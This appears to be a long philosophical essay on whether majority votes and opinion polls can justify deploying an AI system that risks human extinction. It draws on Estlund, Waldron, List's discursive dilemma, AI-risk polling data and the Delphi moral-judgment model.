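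Rae also counts a change that a member opposed as no worse than the failure of one she supported. He notes that a conservative might disagree. In a committee of five, majority rule is best for a member who minds the unwanted change up to one and a half times as much as the failure. Beyond that, she should prefer a rule that requires four votes, and beyond four times as much, unanimity. Ben presumably minds an unwanted gamble with extinction much more than an unwanted delay, so Rae's method would lead him to the two-thirds rule or something stricter.

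### Equality and self-government

Apart from their chances of winning, losing voters might accept majority rule because it treats them as equals. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that people need to act together even though they disagree about justice. In his view, majority voting respects them by giving each person's opinion the greatest weight compatible with giving everyone else's the same weight. Thomas Christiano argues that democracy is valuable in itself because it treats people as equals, with an equal opportunity to influence decisions. He thinks it also matters that citizens can see this equality, which they could not do under a wise ruler who secretly gave everyone's interests equal weight.

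These arguments give Ben a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the result. If he stopped the deployment anyway, he would be treating his own opinion as worth more than Ann's. The arguments also fit their disagreement better than the Rae–Taylor argument does, because Ben is judging what the country owes to future people, not just trying to get something he wants. Waldron and Christiano both think that citizens' judgments about justice deserve equal respect.

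Other defenders of democracy emphasise liberty. In Knight, Landemore and colleagues' *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (2016), the political theorist Nadia Urbinati points out that campaigners such as Susan B. Anthony demanded the vote as a matter of freedom and rights, and did not claim that it would produce correct decisions. She thinks democracy's great contribution is the certainty that citizens can revise any decision. An audience member objected that revising decisions is pointless unless the new ones can be better. Urbinati might answer that people's wishes change and that they are freer if their laws can change too.

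A vote on extinction doesn't fit Urbinati's defence well. A country that votes to hold the system back can vote again next year, but if it votes to deploy and the system kills everyone, nobody will be left to revise the decision. Someone who values democracy because decisions stay open therefore has a reason to be more cautious about deployment than about delay. Ann could answer that the people who die during a delay can't revise the decision either, but the rest of the country still can.

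Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, thinks elections have nothing to do with finding truths about policy. For Horn, an election result is correct if officials counted the votes accurately under a fair procedure, and a vote is correct if it reflects what the voter wants at the time. Suppose a voter shares Ann's values but votes to hold back because the word "extinction" frightens her. Her vote is a mistake on Miller's or Goldman's account, but Horn would count it as correct as long as she really wanted to hold back.

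Landemore has asked why anyone would campaign if no option were truly better. Horn replies that campaigners can still give people reasons to think they would enjoy one result more than another. He also accepts that a cruel population could be perfectly democratic and produce an unpleasant country, because he values self-government for its own sake and doesn't expect it to make people wise. His theory can explain why a self-governing country would deploy the system after the vote, but he doesn't try to prove that citizens have a duty to obey, so it leaves open whether Ben has to go along with the decision.

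The philosopher Michael Hannon has suggested that democratic debate should aim at empathetic understanding, which he distinguishes from the pursuit of truth. Through such debate, Ben might come to see why a dying patient wants the system so badly, and Ann might come to see why the end of humanity seems to Ben worse than any number of separate deaths. They would probably take losing better as a result, but would still need a way to decide what to do.

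### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund objects that if fairness were the main reason to value democracy, we could toss a coin instead. A coin toss gives all citizens equal influence, namely none, and costs far less than an election. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, so he concludes that democracy must offer something besides fairness. Landemore makes the same objection using the idea of a "queen for a day". She adds that in a large democracy, one vote has almost no effect on the result anyway.

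The natural reply is that a coin ignores what people think. Suppose a rule declares every vote a tie and an official then tosses a coin. The rule works for any combination of votes and treats all voters and both options equally. It fails only one of May's conditions, positive responsiveness, because no change in the votes can break the tie. Answering Estlund's challenge therefore requires explaining why a decision should respond to people's votes if the votes are not evidence of what is right.

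Estlund himself suggests that we expect people's views to be intelligent, or at least more intelligent than a coin. Horn thinks he has overlooked a simpler explanation: a self-governing society has to do what its citizens say they want. Horn's explanation works well for small matters. Friends vote on where to eat because more of them will then get the food they want, and nobody has to believe that the majority has better taste. Majority rule also satisfies more voters than a random choice does. If voters are split 60 to 40, majority rule satisfies 60% of them, while on average a coin toss satisfies 50% and a "queen" drawn by lot from the voters satisfies 52%.

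People's wishes are a weaker justification when they are deciding what happens to someone else. If most jurors simply wanted a defendant in prison, the fact that they had equal votes would not justify convicting him. A vote on AI is partly like a group choosing a restaurant, because the voters themselves will live longer or die as a result. It is also like a trial in part, because other people will share the risk.

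Drawing a voter by lot would give Ben's side a 40% chance of deciding, while majority rule gives it none. A minority that loses every vote could reasonably consider the lottery fairer. Horn admits that persistent minorities are a problem for majority rule and that a good system of government may need further principles to protect them.

### Can a wrong decision still bind people?

Estlund's epistemic proceduralism combines fairness with the ability to make good decisions. It holds that democratic decisions have authority because the procedure that produces them does better than chance and can be accepted by people with very different outlooks. A particular decision can bind citizens even when it is wrong.

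Estlund compares this with a criminal trial. Even when a jury reaches the wrong verdict after a proper trial, a jailer shouldn't free a convicted man just because she believes he is innocent, and neighbours shouldn't punish a guilty man who was acquitted. Nobody would owe this respect to verdicts chosen at random, so the jury's accuracy matters even when it makes a mistake. Losing voters don't have to change their minds, as they would if a jury theorem had shown that the majority was almost certainly right. Estlund says the procedure gives them moral reasons to obey, but they can form their opinions about justice however they think best.

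His view also avoids giving power to whoever knows most. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even if some people are better at making political decisions, others can reasonably doubt it, and he thinks no one may rule them on the basis of a claim they can reasonably reject. He sets aside objections from people with vicious outlooks, such as those who think their race should rule others. Ann and Ben both seem reasonable, so neither could rule the other just by being right about future people.

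Citizens usually haven't agreed to obey their government, and Estlund's explanation of why they should obey it anyway is more controversial. He argues that if it would have been wrong to refuse consent, you can be bound as if you had given it. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system or a decent democracy. But he applies this argument to authority, and doubts that it works for coercion or other invasive acts. Exposing someone to a 5% risk of death seems fairly invasive, so the argument might show that Ben shouldn't sabotage a deployment his country has voted for without showing that he has in effect consented to the risk.

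Epistemic proceduralism still requires decisions to be right or wrong. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff doubts that reliability gives democracy authority over people's aims. He imagines that a passenger on a plane has a heart attack and only his wife knows how to save him. If she can't do it herself and tells Viehoff what to do, he should obey. But in that case it is already settled that they ought to save the passenger, whereas a state also decides which aims are worth pursuing. Viehoff argues that reliability would give democracy authority over aims only if democracy judged them better than individual citizens do and citizens could tell that it did.

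Ann and Ben have the same problem, since they agree about the risk and disagree about what to aim for. If nothing makes either of them right, no procedure can judge between them better than chance. Estlund could still appeal to democracy's record across many decisions. A court that usually reaches the right verdict may keep its authority in a rare case where the law gives no answer, because everyone is better off if people don't decide for themselves which verdicts to obey. By the same reasoning, a democracy that is usually right about schools and hospitals might have authority over a question with no correct answer. This seems a good argument for obeying an ordinary law of that kind, but it is less persuasive when one decision could do more harm than all the others put together.

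### Does fairness bring moral realism back?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks how to choose moral principles for AI systems when people disagree about morality. He argues that the main challenge is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. One approach he considers is to combine people's views through methods such as voting. The aim is to prevent some people from imposing their values on everyone else.

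Gabriel points out that engineers can't avoid moral questions by having an AI system learn its values from human behaviour. They would still have to decide whose behaviour to use, and whether to leave out people who are clearly unethical. A vote raises similar questions, because someone has to decide who votes and which voting rule to use. The idea that people shouldn't impose their values on others is also a moral claim, and so is the idea that Ben should accept the result of a fair vote.

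If Ben asks why he should accept it, we can't just answer that most people think he should. He could ask why he should accept their view, and another vote would raise the same question. The justification has to end with a moral claim that doesn't get its force from a vote. A critic might conclude that we still need moral realism, because we stopped assuming a moral fact about future people but now seem to need one about fairness.

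The procedural claim needs only whatever status moral claims have in general, not a fact of that kind. A realist can say it is simply true that fair votes bind people. A constructivist can say that people would agree to be bound by them under suitable conditions, and an expressivist can express a commitment to respecting fair votes, including those she loses. Estlund says he uses "moral truth" in a minimal sense, in which if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Horn quotes the philosopher Everett Hall, who treated the equal worth of people's free choices as a "frankly ethical postulate or article of faith".

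No particular theory of morality has to be right for majority decisions to bind people, but the claim that they do is only as strong as the theory allows any moral claim to be. For a subjectivist, it applies only to people who accept it. An error theorist has to say that Ben has no moral duty to accept the result, just as she has to say that murder isn't morally wrong. She could still offer Ben practical reasons to comply, since he will probably want to live peacefully with his neighbours and win some future votes. But he might not find those reasons strong enough if he thinks the future of humanity is at stake.

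Expressivists and realists both have to explain why Ben's commitment to fair votes should override his concern for future people. For an expressivist, the question is why one attitude should override another. Even if the realist is right that it is a fact that fair votes bind people and also a fact that future people matter, Ben still has to decide which matters more in this case, and realism doesn't imply that fairness does.

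The procedural claim has one advantage over a jury theorem, which applies to Ann and Ben's vote only if the question that divides them has a correct answer. They need only share some views about fairness to accept the vote as fair, and people who disagree about future generations often do.

### Who has no vote?

Ann and Ben could both believe in fair procedures but disagree about whether majority rule is fair. It counts a mild preference as much as a desperate one, so most voters can get a small benefit from a decision that does terrible harm to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's result that total welfare is highest when each person's vote has a weight proportional to how much that person stands to gain or lose.

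This would be hard to do in a vote on AI. People could claim to care more than they do in order to get more votes. Some stakes would be easier to estimate, such as those of a patient who will die within a year without a cure. But Ben is mainly concerned for other people, so if we count only what he personally stands to lose, we leave out his reason for voting. The people he is worried about also have stakes, but they don't have votes.

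Many people alive now would also have no say. Fifty million voters in one country make up less than 1% of the world's eight billion people, and the rest would face the same risk of extinction. The argument from equality gives Ben a reason to accept the result, because he had an equal say and lost, but it gives a foreigner none. A vote to hold the system back would affect her too, if it denied her a cure. Horn discusses two principles that might limit what a majority may do, one giving more weight to people closer to a policy's effects and the other allowing citizens to leave. Neither helps much here, because everyone is equally close to extinction and nobody can move away from it.

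A worldwide vote would include foreigners but leave out children, who make up about three in ten of the people alive. They have the most years to lose if the system kills everyone, and perhaps the most to gain if it works. Parents could vote for them, but a seriously ill parent might have different interests from a healthy child.

Future people can't vote. The country could appoint guardians to vote for them, but it would have to decide how many votes the guardians should have. Suppose living voters split 60 to 40 for deployment and the guardians all voted to hold the system back. The guardians would change the result if they had more than one vote for every five living voters. They might instead vote to deploy if they thought a delay would permanently deprive later generations of the benefits. Ann would want to give the guardians no votes, and Ben would want to give them a great many. If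 the country lets only living people vote, it has already adopted Ann's answer in how it counts votes, although Ben may still persuade some voters to consider future people.

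## What can polls and public votes on AI risk be taken to show?

In the imaginary votes between Ann's side and Ben's, everyone knew the risk of extinction. Real voters disagree about the risk as well as about values, and a single yes-or-no vote on whether to deploy a system doesn't separate the two disagreements. A government could instead ask voters about the risk and their values separately, then work out the decision from their answers. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions even if the same people vote with the same views.

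### One question or two?

Suppose deployment is right if and only if the risk of extinction is below 5% and a risk below 5% is worth taking. Three voters accept this and judge the two conditions as follows.

| Voter | Is the risk below 5%? | Is a risk below 5% worth taking? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farid | Yes | No | No |
| Grace | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

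If they vote on the two premises, majorities accept both, which implies that the group should deploy. If they vote directly on deployment, they reject it by two to one, although no individual voter is inconsistent. List explains in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that legal scholars first discussed this problem as the "doctrinal paradox". He calculates that if every combination of individual opinions is equally likely, the two methods give different results in about a quarter of cases for a large group. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, so we can't infer from this how often the conflict happens in practice.

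When the methods disagree, we want to know which to trust. Suppose both premises are true, so that deployment is right, and each voter has a 0.7 chance of judging each premise correctly. If these judgments are independent, a voter gets both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Slightly fewer than half the voters will therefore favour deployment, and a large direct vote will almost certainly give the wrong answer.

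| Number of voters | Chance that a direct vote favours deployment | Chance that votes on the premises favour deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.42 | above 0.999 |
| 1,001 | 0.26 | above 0.999 |
| 10,001 | 0.02 | above 0.999 |

The same thing happens whenever competence on each of the two premises is between 0.5 and about 0.71. List shows that the upper limit rises to 0.79 with three premises and 0.84 with four. A real AI decision could easily depend on four, such as whether the benefits would arrive, whether waiting would fail to reduce the risk, how likely extinction is and how much future people count. Suppose deployment is right only when all four answers support it, and each voter has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. A large direct vote will then reject deployment even when it is right.

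In a direct vote, a large electorate rejects deployment whether or not deployment is right, so it gets the right answer only when holding back is right. In the example with two premises, 79% of voters are expected to reject deployment if exactly one premise is false, and 91% if both are. List compares the direct vote to a diagnostic test that gives nearly every patient the same result.

Ann would learn almost nothing from losing such a vote, though she might learn something from the margin. A 51% vote against deployment is what we would expect if deployment were right, whereas 79% would suggest that it is wrong. The theory therefore has the odd consequence that a narrow majority against deployment can be evidence for deployment, though nobody could interpret a real result this way without knowing how competent the voters were.

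### When is a direct vote better?

People sometimes know that something is wrong without knowing what. List imagines experts who have to decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. They may be good at telling that there is a fault but bad at finding it.

Something similar could happen with an AI system that is safe only if three safeguards all work. Suppose 60% of the experts think one of the safeguards will fail, but they are evenly split over which. Then 80% of the experts approve each safeguard, so the system would pass if they voted on each one separately. If they voted directly on whether the system is safe, they would reject it by 60 to 40. The direct vote is the better method if the majority is right that something will fail. Many people who worry about AI seem to be in a similar position, in that they expect something to go wrong but disagree about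 what.

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, find that direct votes also tend to do better when there are few voters, their competence is low, and each premise is unlikely to be true. This is because people who vote directly are more likely to be right by accident. Suppose the risk is below 5% but isn't worth taking. Grace thinks that the risk is higher and that a risk below 5% would be worth taking. She is wrong on both points, but she still votes to hold back, which is correct.

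Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006) calls voting on premises "universally superior" for reaching the truth for the right reasons. Suppose three voters each have a 60% chance of judging a premise correctly, and each premise independently has a 20% chance of being true. By the paper's formulas, a direct vote is then right 88% of the time, while votes on the premises lead to the right decision 82% of the time. But the direct vote is right for the right reasons, with most voters correct about both premises, only 30% of the time, while the votes on the premises get both premises right 42% of the time.

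Even the 88% is less impressive than it looks, because deployment is right only 4% of the time in this example. A committee that rejected every proposal without reading it would be right 96% of the time. List objects to overall success rates for this reason. Similarly, a test for a rare disease that came back negative for every patient would nearly always be right, but it would be useless because it would never detect the disease.

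The losing side also learns more from separate votes. If Ann loses a direct vote, she doesn't know whether the majority thinks extinction is more likely than she does or cares more about it. If people vote on the premises, she can see which premise most of them rejected and challenge their reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that this matters to defenders of deliberative democracy, who want citizens to be able to contest the reasons for a decision.

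### Tracking the facts and counting the values

The calculations so far have assumed that each premise is either true or false. List claims only that these voting methods can track the truth on factual matters, and Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that some questions have no independent right answer. Whether the risk is below 5% is a factual question, but whether such a risk is worth taking is a moral one. A realist can say that a voter has a 0.7 chance of judging each correctly. For an error theorist, competence on the moral question is undefined, so we can't calculate the 0.49.

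An error theorist can still use separate votes on the size of a risk and on whether to accept it. She can treat the first as a judgment of fact and the second as a count of people's values. Suppose 70% of a large electorate says the risk is below 5%, and 70% says they would accept a risk that small. If voters are competent about AI, she can conclude that the risk is probably below 5%. She can also conclude that most voters would accept such a risk, but not that accepting it is right.

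A direct vote on deployment can mislead even someone who only wants to count voters' preferences. Suppose 70% of voters would support deployment if the risk were below 5%, and 30% would oppose it even then. The risk is below 5%, but each voter has only a 0.7 chance of knowing this. If everyone knew, deployment would win with 70% of the vote. Instead it gets 49%, because only 70% of the voters willing to accept the risk know how low it is.

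The 30% vote to hold back no matter what they believe about the risk, so the mistakes on the two sides don't cancel out. Miller found that a well-informed minority can defeat a less informed majority. In this example, the minority wins because it needs less information, not because it has more. A moral majoritarian therefore has a reason to ask two questions even if there are no moral facts beyond people's values.

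It also matters who chooses the 5% figure. Ann would accept a risk of 10% and Ben would refuse a risk of 1%, so neither agrees that deployment is right exactly when both premises are true. The government could avoid choosing a figure by asking each voter to estimate the risk and to state the highest risk they would accept.

| Voter | Estimated risk | Highest risk worth accepting | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
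| Eva | 4% | 5% | Yes |
| Farid | 1% | 0.5% | No |
| Grace | 10% | 8% | No |
| Median | 4% | 5% | |

The median risk estimate is below the median threshold, which favours deployment, but a direct vote still rejects deployment by two to one. Farid and Grace oppose it for different reasons. Farid thinks the risk is very low but is unusually unwilling to take it. Grace is willing to take a larger risk than the others but thinks this one is larger still. If experts showed convincingly that the risk was 4%, Grace would change her vote and Farid would not.

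No clever design removes the problem completely. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting method can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of consistent opinions;
- give every voter equal weight;
- treat every question alike;
- answer every question;
- always give consistent answers.

If a group votes on the premises (the risk and its acceptability) and lets those votes settle whether to deploy, it no longer treats every question alike. Voting only on deployment avoids contradiction because the group then has no official view about the premises. Someone who thinks the risk is a fact to be found, while its acceptability is a matter of values to be counted by vote, already has a reason to treat the questions differently.

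### What have pollsters asked about AI?

Pollsters have mostly asked people for their conclusions about AI development. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) cover polls in which Americans chose between careful and rapid development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a more recent poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which people judged the current speed. The table also includes a 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute and described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

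| Poll | People asked | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 (Vox) | 1,001 Americans | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | Americans | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Fox News) | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
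| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Large majorities prefer caution in all four polls. We can't tell from the results whether that is because they think AI is very dangerous or because they are unwilling to accept even a small danger. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic thought the 2023 poll showed that ordinary people were more likely to favour "a precautionary principle". But people with Ann's values, whose threshold is 20%, would also want to slow down if they thought the risk was 30%.

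The options in a poll can make the answers harder to interpret. Fox's poll offered rapid progress only as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, so someone who wanted it in order to cure diseases could not choose it without endorsing that aim. Ann could also have chosen careful development, because she would rather have a 2% risk than a 5% one. A government deciding whether to deploy would need to know that she would still accept 5% if she had to.

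People who agree on how fast AI should develop may also have different reasons. List imagines legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat but disagree about why, so a majority rejects each proposed reason. Similarly, one voter might want to slow AI to protect jobs, another to protect the environment and a third to prevent extinction. All three would vote to slow AI, but they would reject each reason by two to one.

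The AP-NORC poll gives some evidence of this variety. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm. A truck driver from Minnesota told reporters that his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. The 64% who said AI was developing too fast are therefore not all on Ben's side.

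CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

These views are compatible if America could slow down and still stay ahead, or if China slowed down too. But suppose most Americans also thought that slowing down would mean falling behind. Their majority views would then be inconsistent, though each person's views might still make sense:

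- A third might think America must stay ahead and can't do so if it slows down, so they oppose slowing down.
- A third might think it must stay ahead but can slow down without losing its lead, so they favour slowing down.
- A third might think slowing down would cost America its lead, but that keeping the lead isn't essential, so they favour slowing down too.

Two thirds of the population would support the majority view on each of the three questions. A government could not follow public opinion on all three, and it would be a mistake to blame this on voters being confused.

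### Surveys that ask about one thing at a time

Some pollsters have asked about the facts alone. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers. The question doesn't mention AI, so it is a good way to find out whether people think of it themselves. But it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Ann and Ben would both list AI, and so might someone who thought the risk was one in a million.

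*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that measured belief and priority separately. 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top issue.

So only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. About one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely gave AI that priority, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether people prioritized AI.

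Indifference to future generations can't easily explain this. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely puts the risk above both Ann's and Ben's thresholds, so they should want to prevent it even if they share Ann's values. Jain's title gives another explanation, that people "don't care", but the survey doesn't establish this. Some might expect extinction only in the distant future or think that no government can prevent it. Others might care about it a great deal and still worry more about paying for housing and healthcare. Many people who call extinction likely may also not believe it in the way they believe everyday facts, such as when their rent is due.

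Coleman and colleagues came closer to asking for a risk threshold, but their question offered no benefits in return for the risk. A more useful question for a vote on deployment would describe the benefits, tell everyone in a group to assume the same risk, and ask whether to go ahead. By varying that risk between groups, pollsters could estimate how many people would accept a risk of 1%, 5% or 20%. They would then be measuring people's values without distortion from differences in factual belief.

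### What could different theories of morality make of a poll?

One advantage of polls over referendums is random sampling. Fox's pollsters drew their 1,001 voters at random from a national file, and a result of about 80% to 20% is far outside the three-point margin of error. It is therefore safe to say that most registered voters would choose careful development if asked the same question. As with a random sample under moral majoritarianism, this conclusion doesn't depend on the voters being competent.

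A moral majoritarian would then say that careful development is correct for American voters if their answers reflect what their own values favour. Someone who thinks moral truth differs from voter to voter must similarly assume that people who prefer speed don't make far more mistakes than others about what suits them. A conventionalist could take the poll as evidence of a norm in favour of caution, but the norm would be too vague to settle whether a 5% risk of extinction violates it.

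A moral realist can't conclude from the poll alone that careful development is right. Goodin and Estlund's method implies that these voters' average competence was about 0.8 if careful development is right and about 0.2 if it is not. Selecting voters at random also doesn't make their errors independent. If they all follow the same misleading news, the poll will accurately measure the views of a misled public.

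Quasi-realists also need a reason to think that poll respondents and voters are good judges. Simple expressivists and error theorists learn from the results only what people approve of or want, though they can use this to predict an election or decide what to support.

A constructivist might want people to study and discuss the question before answering, as the randomly chosen members of a citizens' assembly do. List thinks discussion might also prevent majorities from contradicting themselves, because it could produce what he calls unidimensional alignment. People are aligned in this way if we can line them up in a single order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other.

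Suppose discussion persuades Grace, who already thinks the risk is above 5%, that even a risk below 5% would not be worth taking. The three voters can now be ranked from boldest to most cautious as Eva, Farid and Grace. Two of them think the risk is below 5%, two think a risk that small isn't worth taking, and two reject deployment. The majority agrees with Farid on every question, so its views are as consistent as his.

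But people's opinions about the risk can be consistent with their values and still be wrong, because they may have started to believe whatever suits those values. Grace, for example, might exaggerate the danger because she has come to dislike the gamble. The assembly would then give clearer guidance about what its members want, but less reliable guidance about the size of the risk. To guard against this, the organisers could ask members to estimate the risk before they discuss whether it is worth taking.

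### Teaching AI systems what most people think

AI researchers also collect people's moral judgments to train systems on them. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced an early example, Delphi, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgments from ordinary people about everyday situations. If a user typed "ignoring a phone call from my friend", Delphi labelled it rude. If the user added that the two friends had just had a fight, Delphi labelled ignoring the call reasonable.

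Delphi gave the "correct" answer in 92.8% of test cases, but people's judgments set the standard of correctness, with majority votes deciding at least some of the answers. The figure therefore measures how well Delphi predicted what people thought. In a revised version of their paper that answers critics, Jiang and colleagues distinguish the claim that people think abandoning babies is bad from the claim that it is bad. They say that inferring the second kind of claim from the first requires a further argument, which they don't provide.

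They also give a realist and an anti-realist interpretation of their method, without choosing between them. The realist interpretation compares moral judgments to guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. Individual guesses may be far off, but their average can be close to the truth. Similarly, averaging moral judgments perhaps brings us closer to moral facts. On the anti-realist interpretation, the judgments are a first approximation to the "source material" from which people construct morality.

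The marble comparison works only if overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. If the curved glass makes the jar look fuller to everyone, the average will be too high no matter how many people guess. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi mainly reflects the moral views of the United States in the 21st century. If those views are mistaken in some consistent way, asking more Americans won't correct the mistake. We could check the average by counting the marbles, but we have no similar way to check a moral judgment.

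The anti-realist interpretation suits constructivists better than other anti-realists. An error theorist would say that nothing people build from these judgments is morally true. Even a constructivist needs to revise the judgments before they can serve as a moral standard. Jiang and colleagues appeal to Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. A majority opinion is a starting point for this process, and people may have to reject it.

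When the researchers tested Delphi for prejudice, they reasonably relied on a moral standard they had chosen independently of their crowd of annotators, rather than on popular opinion. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to produce about 8,000 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and the researchers counted every disagreement as evidence of bias. They acknowledge that not everyone accepts the Declaration.

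Critics also objected that people's conflicting judgments could not be the basis for consistent moral principles. Jiang and colleagues reply that the judgments can be inconsistent at the start as long as the final principles are not. The discursive dilemma is a harder problem, because majority judgments can contradict each other even when each person's judgments are consistent. Removing confused annotators would therefore not guarantee a consistent set of majority judgments to learn from.

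### Is a share of the population a probability?

Some researchers turn counts of moral views into probabilities. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) discuss methods for making decisions under moral uncertainty. These methods weight each ethical theory's verdicts by its credence, which normally means a degree of belief in the theory. To represent a society, Szabo and Modgil use the share of people who endorse a theory as its credence. If half the population prefers one theory and half another, each gets a credence of 0.5.

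This is easy to defend if a credence is only a name for a group's influence on the decision, but harder if it is the probability that the group is right. In a large vote with independent voters, a jury theorem would imply that Ann's 60% side is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, depending on the voters' competence, rather than 60% likely to be right. If there is no moral fact, the 60% cannot be a probability of being right.

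The choice between these meanings can reverse a decision. At a 5% risk, deployment has a net value of 7.5 years for each living person by Ann's figures and minus 190.5 years by Ben's. If 60% of people share Ann's values and 40% share Ben's, the weighted average is about minus 72 years, so the system stays switched off despite Ann's majority. It would stay off even if only 4% of people shared Ben's values, because he thinks so much more is at stake.

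Szabo and Modgil call an outcome "fanatical" when a theory with very little support has such a large effect, and they cite work on methods that avoid this. Whether it is objectionable depends on what the 4% means. Someone who is 96% confident in Ann's values might still hold back because of a 4% chance that Ben is right, much as people insure their houses against unlikely fires. But if 96% of people are certain that Ann is right and 4% are certain that Ben is, nobody has that doubt, so letting the 4% decide requires a separate argument about fairness to minorities.

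Szabo and Modgil also argue that popularity alone should not determine a theory's weight. In their example, a small firefighting robot has to choose between rescuing a patient and protecting a supply of insulin that might save many more people. The insulin matters most if a military blockade continues, which the robot can't predict well. They conclude that the robot should follow the rule to rescue people in immediate danger, even if most people prefer to judge actions by their consequences.

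Their reason may be a good one, since a theory that depends on predictions is less useful when the predictions are poor. But it is a judgment about how to make moral decisions, and the public did not make that judgment by endorsing one theory or another. Someone designing a vote on AI would face the same issue, because the probability of extinction is also very hard to estimate. Before adding up people's values, the designer would have to decide how much weight to give values that depend on that estimate.

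Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, denies that popularity settles what AI systems should do. He points out that a discriminatory policy can have strong public support and still be unjust, and that a system trained to please its raters is not necessarily just either. He describes people's preferences as "evidence relevant to alignment", meaning evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard for its behavior. A realist and an anti-realist could both accept this while disagreeing about what the final standard is. Gabriel's proposal to look for principles that people can accept as fair is one attempt to proceed without resolving that disagreement.

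Neuman also warns that a single moderate answer can hide several incompatible views. Suppose 60% of people would accept a risk of up to 20%, as Ann would, and 40% would accept no more than 0.25%, as Ben would. The average threshold is about 12%, which nobody holds. If the risk were 15%, a system that followed the majority would deploy and one that followed the average would not, even though both had learned from the same people.
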